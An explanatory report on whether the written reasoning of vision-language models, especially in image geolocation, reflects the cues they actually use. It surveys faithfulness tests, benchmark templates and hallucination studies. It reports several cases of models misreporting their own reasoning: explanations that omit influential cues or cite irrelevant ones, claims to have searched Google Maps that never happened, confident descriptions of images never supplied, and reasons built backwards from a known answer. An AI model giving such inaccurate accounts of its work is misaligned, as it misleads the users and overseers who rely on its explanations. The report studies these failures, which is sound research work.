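# Whether the visual reasoning that multimodal models write out reflects the cues they use

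## What a written visual explanation is and what would make it faithful

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. When asked where a street photo was taken, it will usually name a city and give reasons, such as the tram, the paving, or the language on a shop sign. The reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its answer is called a chain of thought. Some users let the model write it freely, and others supply a fixed form with entries such as "landmarks" or "text and signage". Either way, the result reads like an account of how the model reached its answer.

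Some research relies on such accounts being faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true record of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### From pixels to an answer

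In the most common design, a neural network called a visual encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. After a further conversion, these lists enter the language model as visual tokens, alongside the tokens for the words of the question. A token is the unit a language model works in, often a word or part of one. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers, and within each layer an operation called attention moves information from token to token. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model generates both "yellow tram" and "Lisbon" this way.

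This procedure does not ensure that the sentence about the tram causes the model to write "Lisbon". By the time the model writes its first reason, the visual tokens have already gone through every layer, and the internal state may already favour one city. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, describe two routes from the image to the answer. One goes through the written chain. The other goes directly from the internal features to the answer, through a chance correlation or a habit of language, and the chain justifies the answer afterwards. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, raise a third possibility, that a hidden factor produces both the text and the answer.

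A written explanation also differs in form from the model's computation, because a text gives one step after another while a model computes many things in parallel. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of about that size with features that did the addition. When the researchers asked for its method, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

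Training can widen the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a system that learns to explain from human-written explanations is not guaranteed to produce explanations that match its computation. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that demand for user-friendly products can also widen it.

The written reasoning can still affect the answer, because each token becomes input for the next. On hard problems a model may need to write out intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues discuss the view that in such cases the chain of thought is part of the computation. That view is reasonable for algebra but probably applies less to a street photo, because the model can recognise a place in its encoder and layers before it writes any words.

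### Correct, plausible, grounded, faithful

Suppose a model identifies the location of a photo as Lisbon and writes that it sees a yellow tram on a steep street, tiled façades and a shop sign in Portuguese. The answer is correct if the photo comes from Lisbon. The explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, grounded if its claims are true of the image, and faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer.

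Jacovi and Goldberg, who worked on text, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones. The distinction between faithful explanations and merely well-argued ones is just as important. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of vision-language explanations, quotes a definition by Camburu that separates a sound argument for the right answer from a description of the model's decision. Usage varies, and Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to mean what this report calls groundedness.

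Each of the last three properties can hold alone. Suppose the shop sign is illegible, and the model chose Lisbon because the user had typed "our week in Portugal" above the photo. The explanation "The sign is in Portuguese" is plausible because it will satisfy most people who only glance at the picture, but it is neither grounded nor faithful. The explanation "the sky is clear and a white van stands at the kerb, so this is Lisbon" is grounded if the photo shows both details, but it is neither plausible nor faithful, because it would persuade nobody and those details had nothing to do with the model's answer.

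An explanation can be faithful without being accurate. Suppose the model writes that a mark on the kerb reads "Lisboa" when it is plainly an oil stain. If that misreading did sway the answer, the explanation correctly reports what the model relied on, even though it is wrong about the street. That makes it the most useful of the three to an engineer looking for the fault.

Whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether its explanation is faithful. A photo of a street in Porto could show the same tram, tiles and sign, and a model could give an equally convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Uppaal and colleagues found that a model called ThinkLite-VL sometimes gave right answers after describing things that were not in the image, and sometimes described the image accurately but drew wrong conclusions. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization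 in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy exceeded a grounding score in all eight models tested, by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 14.1 for the older CLIP-ViL.

A model can also make a claim that is grounded in the image and then fail to use it. In a geometry problem shown in *Faithful-MR1* (2026), the model Vision-SR1 correctly gives an angle as 55 degrees, based on the figure. Later it gives the same angle as 125 degrees without explaining the change, and it never corrects the error.

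Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, measured the properties separately. They asked four small models whether an image would persuade a viewer of a message, and why. Training on written rationales raised the average share of grounded explanations from 61.5% to 79.3%. But the untrained models still scored highest on a different test, which checked whether a model's confidence fell after an edit weakened the evidence it had cited.

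A reader can check whether an explanation is grounded by looking at the photo, but can't check whether it is faithful that way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a persuasive but unfaithful reason for it, which they say may be the worst case.

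### When a cue counts as used

A cue is any feature of the image or the text that can change the answer, whether or not it is good evidence. The tests of faithfulness share one causal idea, that a model used a cue if changing only that cue changes the answer. For example, an edit might replace the yellow tram in a street image with a white bus and change nothing else. If the model answered "Lisbon" nine times in ten before the edit and four times in ten after it, the model was using the tram as a cue.

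Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a measurement for text questions. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and in 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages, skills and personalities the same, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

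For each concept in a question, Matton and colleagues define a causal effect:

CE = the average, over alternative values c′, of D_KL( P(answer | concept changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. The second score is the share of explanations that name the concept as a reason. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two scores across the question's concepts. It is high when the explanations cite the more important concepts more often.

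One of their medical questions asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned the vital signs, whose effect was 0.07. The first failure is omission, which is leaving out a cue that the model used, and the second is false citation, which is naming a cue that made little or no difference. The estimates are rough, since the interval around this question's overall faithfulness score of −0.27 runs from −0.75 to 0.22. The mismatch was larger for GPT-4o on a question about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 but was never mentioned, while their tasks had an effect of 0.03 and were mentioned every time.

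Barez and colleagues use philosophical terms for the same requirements. They ask that a chain be complete, which rules out omission. They also ask that its steps be causally relevant and that the conclusion depend on them, which rules out false citation. They add soundness, meaning correct reasoning, but concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

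An experimenter can catch an omission only if they already suspect a particular cue. False citations are easier to look for, because the explanation lists the cues to change.

If editing a cue changes the answer, that is good evidence the model used the cue, provided the edit changed nothing else. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it. With the shop sign covered, the tiles alone may still be enough for the model to answer "Lisbon", even if the sign had contributed before. Barez and colleagues describe such backup routes inside language models, where one pathway takes over when another fails. Measuring probabilities instead of the final answer helps somewhat. Edits can also go wrong. Matton and colleagues note that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and a street with its tram cut out may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

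Every test is therefore a proxy. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of such tests can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

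### Origins in text-only models

Researchers first documented the problem in models that handle only text. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased their prompts, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the model's chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which produce long chains before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports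 that when a hint had swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own test of 12 open-weight models, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Whether a reader sees an acknowledgment also depends on which text they read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed the model had an acknowledgment in the thinking text but none in the visible answer.

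### What images add

In a sentence about two nurses, an experimenter can swap "man" and "woman" without changing any other word. It is harder to change a single cue in a photograph. A tram covers many patches, casts a shadow and runs on rails, and the slope, the light and the colour of the stone may all suggest the same city. Lee and colleagues used an image editor to weaken the evidence that a model had cited, and human annotators judged 74.9% of the edits successful.

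A model may also be able to name a visual detail correctly without using the image. A user who asks "Which city with yellow trams is this?" has already mentioned the trams and strongly hinted at Lisbon. The model can write "yellow tram" from the question alone, and the claim will match the image by luck.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such guessing by using 3,000 pairs of nearly identical images. They asked 12 models whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Lv and colleagues conclude that models rely on language habits or guess randomly when they cannot see well. Their figures support this only partly, because seven of the nine open-weight models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs. Lv and colleagues also found cases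 where a model attended to the right region but described the wrong attribute.

Some features of an image may never be put into words. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders on photos with 95% of each image hidden, which made the subject unrecognisable. A simple classifier could still identify the camera's maker from the encoders' output well above chance. For encoders trained to match images to text, it was right more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. In further experiments, traces of the camera and of image compression changed which objects the encoders' output suggested.

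*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, where a photo's subject is correlated with the equipment used to take it. For example, photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of building plots. When the researchers artificially strengthened such correlations, the networks they trained became more sensitive to the traces.

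Many vision-language models use encoders of this kind, although neither team tested a complete model that writes explanations. Something about the camera could therefore make a model more likely to answer Lisbon. A person checking the explanation against the photo could not see that cue, and a form with entries for landmarks and signage has no place to record it.

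## Templates that ask for the evidence in image geolocation

Image geolocation means identifying where a photo was taken. Researchers often have models explain their answers by filling in a form, which makes thousands of explanations easy to compare. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built IMAGEO-Bench this way to test ten models on about 9,300 photos, then used the completed forms to work out which kinds of evidence the models depend on.

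### The form and what models wrote in it

The form starts with image information. The model picks an environment (indoor or outdoor), a scene type (building, scenery, street or mixed) and a setting (urban, suburban, rural or natural). Next come four free-text entries for the reasoning:

- "landmark recognition", for distinctive buildings or natural features
- "text and signage", for street signs, business names and licence plates
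- "cultural indicators", for architecture and regional customs
- "spatial context", for road layout, vegetation and infrastructure

Last comes the answer, which consists of a street address, coordinates and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The prompt includes one completed form, for a photo of the Empire State Building, and all four of its reasoning entries point to New York. This example may encourage a model to fill every entry with supporting evidence, regardless of what led it to its answer. The form has no place to say which clue mattered most or which clues counted against the answer.

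The largest of the three datasets has 6,152 street photos from 396 cities in 123 countries. Another has 2,929 photos of American shops, parks and sights that Google Maps users uploaded, many of them taken indoors. The third has 220 photos that the researchers collected themselves, so that none could have been in the models' training data. The models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, three versions of Google's Gemini, three of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All ten are more than a year older than the strongest models of December 2026. On the street photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right city for 44.1% and the right country for 92.4%. Llama 3.2 11B named the right city for 24.0% and the right country for 66.7%.

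Some of the completed forms give reason for doubt. Given a photo of a bar in Tulum, Mexico, Gemini 2.5 Pro began the landmark entry by identifying the bar as a venue in New York City. Under cultural indicators, it wrote that the décor was of a kind often found in Tulum, but treated this as typical of the New York venue's brand. It reported a confidence of 5. The form puts the reasons before the address, but the model had already named the city in its first reason. Putting the reasons first therefore doesn't ensure that the model works through them before choosing a location.

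For a clinic in Portage, Indiana, the same model wrote that it had used Google Maps and Street View and found an exact match in Valparaiso. Li and colleagues had cut the models off from outside tools, so a reader can tell without an experiment that this search never took place.

### Predicting success from the form

To find out which entries mattered, Li and colleagues used regression, which fits a formula that predicts an outcome from several features. Their logistic regression predicts whether the model named the right city:

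P(right city) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x lists the model's entries as ones and zeros, and w gives each entry a weight. Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of success for photos with that entry divided by the odds for photos with the baseline entry. A second formula, a ridge regression, predicts the logarithm of the distance between the guess and the true location, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

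Both regressions use only four features: environment, scene type, setting and whether the model reported a landmark. On the street photos, nearly all models did better when they had labelled a photo urban or outdoor, and worse when they had labelled it rural, natural or indoor. Nearly every model also did better when it had reported a landmark.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with a landmark weight near zero or negative. Li and colleagues found that Haiku marked a landmark in 99.67% of images, compared with 41.77% for the other models. They conclude that Haiku wrongly marked ordinary structures as landmarks, which made the landmark entry a weaker predictor.

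When an entry hardly varies, the regression also has very few photos to compare against. If the same rate held for all 6,152 street photos, Haiku reported no landmark in about 20 of them. Haiku named the right city in 30.7% of street photos, and at that rate it would get about six of those 20 right. If it got three right, the simple odds ratio for a landmark would be about 2.5, and if it got nine right, the ratio would be about 0.5. A few photos could therefore change the apparent effect of landmarks from strongly helpful to harmful, and Haiku may have used landmarks as much as any other model did.

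How a model phrases its answer also matters, because the form has only a free-text entry for landmarks, which must be converted to a yes or no for the regression. o3 often began this entry by writing that there was no globally iconic landmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a photo of a motorway near Seattle, described the road and its overhead signs as the "primary landmarks".

The formulas fit loosely. On the street photos, the chance that a formula ranked a random success above a random failure ranged from 0.617 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.777 for o3, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance formulas explained at most 17.1% of the variation on those photos and at most 38.9% on any dataset.

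In one passage, Li and colleagues seem to confuse the regression's accuracy with the model's. They credit Llama 4 Maverick with the highest city-level accuracy on two datasets and suggest that it relied on shortcuts such as recognisable logos. But the figure for the street photos, 73.3%, is how often the regression correctly predicted whether Llama 4 would name the right city. Llama 4 did so for only 25.7% of the photos, so always predicting failure would have been correct about 74% of the time.

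### Why success does not reveal reliance

Li and colleagues conclude that models "rely on visual anchors, not holistic understanding". The regressions can't establish this, partly because the features are the models' own labels. For a roadside photo from Colby, Kansas, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a sign for Interstate 80, which does not run through Kansas, and placed the scene in Wyoming. A model's report of text therefore doesn't prove that the text was there. A model may also report a landmark because it has already recognised the place, rather than recognising the place from the landmark.

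The outcome variable is also a problem, because the regressions predict whether the model's answer was right, not which answer it gave. In a photo of an office building in Biloxi, Mississippi, the only text o3 reported was the street number 1721. It answered "1721 River Run, Fort Worth". The number almost certainly influenced the answer, but because the answer was wrong, the photo would count in a regression on success as evidence that text doesn't help.

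Neither regression has a term for text and signage on any of the three datasets. Li and colleagues still describe o3 as relying strongly on text it can read in the image, based on a count of the words in its reasoning, where "sign", "street" and "road" are among the most common. But a model filling in a form with an entry called "text and signage" will write such words whatever it relies on. Even o3's entry for a wooded path in Luxembourg, "No readable text or signage present", adds to the count.

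An appendix has more relevant figures. On the street photos, o3 named the right city 46.6% of the time with text and 24.0% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 48.8% and 21.0% of the time. The gaps were much smaller on the American photos, at 7.2 and 6.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this a text-masking test, which suggests that they covered up the text and asked again. But they also describe it as a comparison of images with and without text, which could mean two different groups of photos. The drop is good evidence that the models use the text if it was covered up, but a gap between two groups of photos could have another cause.

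Suppose a model fills in the form for 100 photos. It reports text in 60 and places 36 of those correctly. It reports no text in the other 40 and places 8 of those correctly. The odds of success are 36 to 24, or 1.5, when the model reports text and 8 to 32, or 0.25, when it doesn't. The odds ratio is 6, which looks like strong evidence that the model reads signs.

Now suppose that this model never uses text. It recognises cities by their buildings, so it places 80% of city photos correctly and none of the rural ones. Most signs are in cities, and the same totals appear:

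| | Text reported | No text reported |
|---|---|---|
| City photos | 36 of 45 correct | 8 of 10 correct |
| Rural photos | 0 of 15 correct | 0 of 30 correct |
| All photos | 36 of 60 correct | 8 of 40 correct |

In the city photos, the model succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the photo contains text, so the odds ratio there is 1. The overall difference arises entirely because signs are more common in some places than in others.

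The regressions in IMAGEO-Bench include the setting, so adding a text term to them would avoid this particular mistake. But the setting label is coarse, so controlling for it would remove only part of the problem. "Urban" covers both a famous square and an anonymous ring road, and the square probably has more signs as well as more distinctive buildings.

### Reasons written with the answer already known

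Some geolocation models learn to explain their answers from explanations written by larger models. The way researchers collect those explanations can disconnect the stated reasons from the answers before training starts.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, wanted a model that would weigh many clues instead of relying on a single landmark, such as the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. They had Qwen2.5-VL-72B and o3 write explanations for about 30,000 photos. The models had to analyse marked regions of each image, combine the clues and then give an answer. But the printed prompt begins with the confirmed country and city, then tells the model to determine the location "INDEPENDENTLY" from visual evidence and not to name the place in the analysis. In the same appendix, Zhou and colleagues write that the models had no access to the true location, which can't be right if they used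 the prompt as printed.

The prompt also requires the model to show how the clues together rule out every other place. A model that already has the answer, Lisbon, can write such an argument for a street that could equally be in Porto. The argument may be grounded and plausible, but it does not record how the model found the place, because the model started with the answer.

Zhou and colleagues had another model judge whether each explanation was consistent and reasonable, and people reviewed 5% of the explanations. Such checks can catch contradictions and invented details, but they are unlikely to catch a sound argument that a model worked out backwards from the answer.

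The researchers then trained a smaller model, HoloGeo, on this material. They rewarded it for marking the same image regions as the annotations, and for reasoning that did not rely on one feature when others were available. On 3,000 photos chosen for their misleading landmarks, it named the right city 27.27% of the time, up from 16.83% before training. The training also taught the model to write about several clues, which it could do even when a single clue had decided the answer. Zhou and colleagues have better evidence of what the model relied on, because they also compared its confidence with the landmark visible and with it masked. By that measure, HoloGeo depended less on landmarks than the original model did.

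In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had two models explain their guesses without giving away the location in the prompt. They also used GeoCLIP, an older kind of system that outputs only coordinates and a confidence score. They kept an explanation for training only if the predicted place was right and the two models agreed on both the place and the reasons. This filter removes many errors, but a correct guess with reasons made up afterwards can pass it as easily as one with the real reasons.

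Their own model, GLOBE, also earned a reward for naming things that were there:

R_vis = (named things that match the list) / (all things named)

The list combined objects that software found in the image with things mentioned in the reference explanation. This mainly rewards groundedness, so an explanation that mentioned only the sky and the road could earn full marks.

### Agreement with human experts

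Another approach is to compare a model's clues with those of experts. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 explanations for 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street-level images. Three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote the explanations.

A language model then scores each of the tested model's clues from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches anything in the expert's explanation. Precision is the average of these scores. Recall is the average when each of the expert's clues is scored against the tested model's clues instead. F1 combines precision and recall.

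| Who wrote the clues | Precision | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 55.06 | 56.69 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.19 | 43.74 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.59 | 43.42 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.68 | 42.31 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.17 | 40.19 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.26 | 24.00 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.78 | 22.41 | 64.4% |
| A language model told the place but not shown the photo | 27.91 | 18.13 | not applicable |

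The experts agree only moderately on the clues, although each nearly always names the right country. The clues a model cites may therefore differ from an expert's and still be the ones it used. Talreja and colleagues acknowledge that entirely different sets of true clues could lead to the same guess, though they think this unlikely.

A match with the experts also doesn't show that a model used the clues it named. The language model in the last row wrote its clues without seeing the photo, yet it had higher precision than all four small open-weight models in the test, which had seen it. It had the advantage of knowing the place, while those four got the country wrong in roughly a third of scenes. Still, its result shows that a model can guess some of what an expert would mention from the place alone. The language model that does the scoring doesn't see the photo either, so a clue can earn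 points without being in the picture.

Talreja and colleagues read the low-scoring explanations and found that the text tended to state a conclusion and then justify it. Their prompt may have contributed, since it asked for the guess before the evidence. They also found models claiming to have consulted Google Maps or Google Earth, which the models could not do.

In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measure "reasoning faithfulness" by agreement with GeoRC's explanations. Their system, GeoSkill, looks up short written rules before it answers, such as one that warns against choosing East Africa based only on banana plants and palms. GeoSkill reached an F1 of 60.31, above the experts' agreement with each other, although the two teams may have scored the explanations differently. Yang and colleagues also report 48.93 for GeoCLIP,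 but that score is hard to interpret because GeoCLIP outputs coordinates and gives no reasons to compare.

GeoSkill's first rules came from explanations by GeoGuessr champions, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared way of writing. The system scored 56.88 without rules and 57.56 with randomly chosen ones. Picking relevant rules and ordering them accounted for most of the remaining gain.

A high score suggests that a model can name the clues an expert would look for, which is useful to someone who wants to check an answer or learn the game. The score doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without those clues.

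### A format that changes the answer

The IMAGEO-Bench form leaves the model's reasons and answer unchanged. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) presents a stricter system, tested on multiple-choice questions from school science and university subjects. When a question includes an image, the model must fill in four blocks: observations, summary, reasoning and conclusion. Each reasoning step must cite a retrieved passage or state that it comes from "domain knowledge".

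Software then edits the result. It adds citations to uncited claims when a retrieved passage matches well enough. It also scores the reasoning against each possible answer. If another answer outscores the stated one by more than a set margin, the software replaces the stated answer, which Rao and colleagues describe as silent correction.

The correction has a sensible purpose, because small models sometimes reason their way to one option and then write the letter of another. But with the correction in place, a match between the reasons and the answer doesn't show that the model's own answer followed from those reasons. The added citations have the same weakness, since the model may not have used a passage in its reasoning that the software attached afterwards.

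The system answered 87.1% of 1,000 science questions correctly, but the retrieved passages supported only 40.8% of its reasoning steps. The passages are text, so a step based on the image could count as unsupported. Rao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that many of the correct answers relied on the model's prior knowledge.

Rao and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the added citations or the final checking stage. Giving that version retrieved passages raised the share of supported steps from 12.5% to 31.8%, but accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.4%. They think some passages distracted the model. If so, the passages influenced its answers, sometimes by leading it to the wrong one.

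## When the evidence is missing

One photo in IMAGEO-Bench shows a playground in Bay Village, Ohio, with a small brown sign on a post. In the "text and signage" entry, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the sign was illegible and did not help identify the place. It then gave the location as Continental Place in Glen Cove, New York, nearly 700 kilometres away, with the highest possible confidence. Its statement about the sign is a report of missing evidence, meaning a statement that some kind of evidence is absent or unreadable.

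Li and colleagues print several other forms that combine such a report with a specific answer:

| Photo | Model | Text entry | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge at night, Mackinaw City, Michigan | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No legible text | Alexander Henry Park, Mackinaw City | 5 |
| Bar in Tulum, Mexico | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No legible text that helps | 76 Varick Street, New York | 5 |
| Wooded path, Echternach, Luxembourg | o3 | No readable text | Moselpromenade 1, Cochem, Germany | 2 |
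| Walled garden, Mount Vernon, USA | o3 | No readable text | 10 Rue du Maréchal Joffre, Versailles | 2 |

The exact addresses reveal less than they seem to. The prompt requires one location, down to the street, and has no option for "unknown". A model that follows it will name a street even when it can identify the region only roughly.

Such a form could come about in three ways. The report may be true, with other cues deciding the answer. That is the likely explanation for the Michigan photo, where the model identified the Mackinac Bridge by its towers. Or the model may have used lettering that it did not report, since a sign too blurred to transcribe can still leave traces in the visual tokens that favour one place. Or the answer may have come from a prior, meaning the model's bias towards certain answers before it processes any detail, and the model filled in the other entries to match.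 o3 wrote that the handrail, ivy and stucco house in the Luxembourg photo were typical of small towns in western Germany's river valleys. Those details fit many places, so o3 may have selected Cochem first and then produced reasons for it.

### Editing the text and recording both the entry and the answer

An experimenter can test for unreported lettering by changing the text in the photo and recording the text entry and the answer each time. Outputs vary from run to run, so each version of the photo needs many runs.

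Suppose a model answers "Cochem" in 14 of 20 runs on a photo with a blurred number plate, and always reports that it sees no readable text. When the experimenter paints out the plate, "Cochem" drops to 5 of 20. As a control, the experimenter instead paints out a patch of bare wall of the same size, and "Cochem" stays at 13 of 20. The plate therefore influenced the answer, but the model's written reasoning left it out. If painting out the plate had also left "Cochem" at 13, there would be little reason to suspect that the model used the lettering without reporting it.

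The reverse edit adds a clear sign that names some other place:

| | Answer moves to the place on the sign | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entry mentions the sign | The model read the sign and used it | The model read the sign, but other evidence outweighed it |
| Entry still reports no text | The model used the sign without reporting it | Nothing suggests that the model read the sign |

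These edits can reveal that the model used lettering it didn't report, but they can't distinguish a true report from an answer that came from a prior, because the lettering makes no difference in either case. Distinguishing them requires editing the cues in the other entries too. If the model still answers "Cochem" after the handrail, the ivy and the house are removed, or gives that answer for almost any wooded path, the prior is the better explanation.

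No published study appears to have run this test. Li and colleagues compared results with and without visible text, but they reported only the answers, not whether the text entries also changed.

*GeoCloak* (2026), which proposes photo edits to protect privacy, describes a model that placed a photo in Columbus, Ohio, citing mainly a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. After the researchers edited out the shopfront, the model gave the same location but cited other details. The new explanation may be accurate, since a model can use weaker cues when a strong one is gone. Or it could be a fresh justification for an answer that never depended on the shopfront. The researchers also found that adding a plausible but misleading cue sometimes changed the predicted place.

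### Predicting what a missing input would change

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran a related test that withheld a whole input instead of lettering in a photo. They gave a model one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked for the film's genres. In the same response, the model had to predict what it would answer with both inputs and say whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the prediction.

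They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026, and eight open-weight models. The figures below are medians over 20 combinations of model and missing input:

| Task | Model predicted a different answer | Answer actually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |
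| Maximum flow through a network, as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 7.4% |

The answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations, and in the other two they never changed. In the two mathematical tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so the correct answer is the same for both. A model's prediction that its own answer won't change can still be wrong, because it may read one version better than the other.

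The models said that their input was insufficient for only 11.6% of the film questions, and in those cases the answer changed 77.6% of the time. These warnings were therefore worth taking seriously in this test, but they came with only 13.9% of the answers that changed, so the lack of a warning meant very little.

Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The film answers are lists, so one added genre counts as a change, although a looser rule still gave a change rate of 62.9%. The prompt also told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two of the models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far too low. The test measures whether models can predict their own behaviour, not whether the extra input improves their answers.

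Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modality Fault Lines* that removing a whole input changes the task, so any effect may come partly from the unfamiliar format rather than the lost evidence. They instead damaged the inputs, using 273 questions with text, pictures or video, and sound. With heavy noise over the pictures, all 14 models did worse when the text was mildly damaged than when it was badly damaged. The researchers don't claim to know why. The result suggests that a half-legible sign in a photo could affect a model differently from no sign at all, and that an experimenter should try both.

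### Describing an image that nobody supplied

Models also make the opposite error and describe evidence that isn't there. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which a user asks about an image but attaches none. It calls a confident description of the missing image a mirage, to distinguish it from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its account of a real input.

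The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams, satellite views and handwriting. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro also said a newspaper was in Spanish and quoted two mastheads as proof. When allowed less thinking, it said the newspaper was in Chinese and quoted Chinese phrases. Answers like these would look normal in a form's entry for text and signage.

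The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. All the leading models tested averaged more than 60% across the categories, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90% to 100% for most models.

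The measure misses a model that invents an X-ray but hedges its diagnosis, and it counts a confident answer as a mirage even if the answer describes nothing visual. The rate also depends on how people access the model. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces, but the difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

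They included a similar line, "number of image attachments: 1", when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diseases outnumbered normal findings overall, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. Because the prompt falsely announced an image, the experiment best represents a hospital system that loses a file on the way to the model. It may exaggerate what happens when a patient forgets to attach a photo.

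### High scores without images

An answer based on a mirage can still be correct. To measure how often, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

On six public benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

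Some of that is luck, which the formula doesn't subtract. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a university-level benchmark. It scored 76.0% with images, so its mirage score is 63%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, which would give a mirage score of 33%. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get half right. If a model scored 75% on it with images, guessing alone would give a mirage score of 67%.

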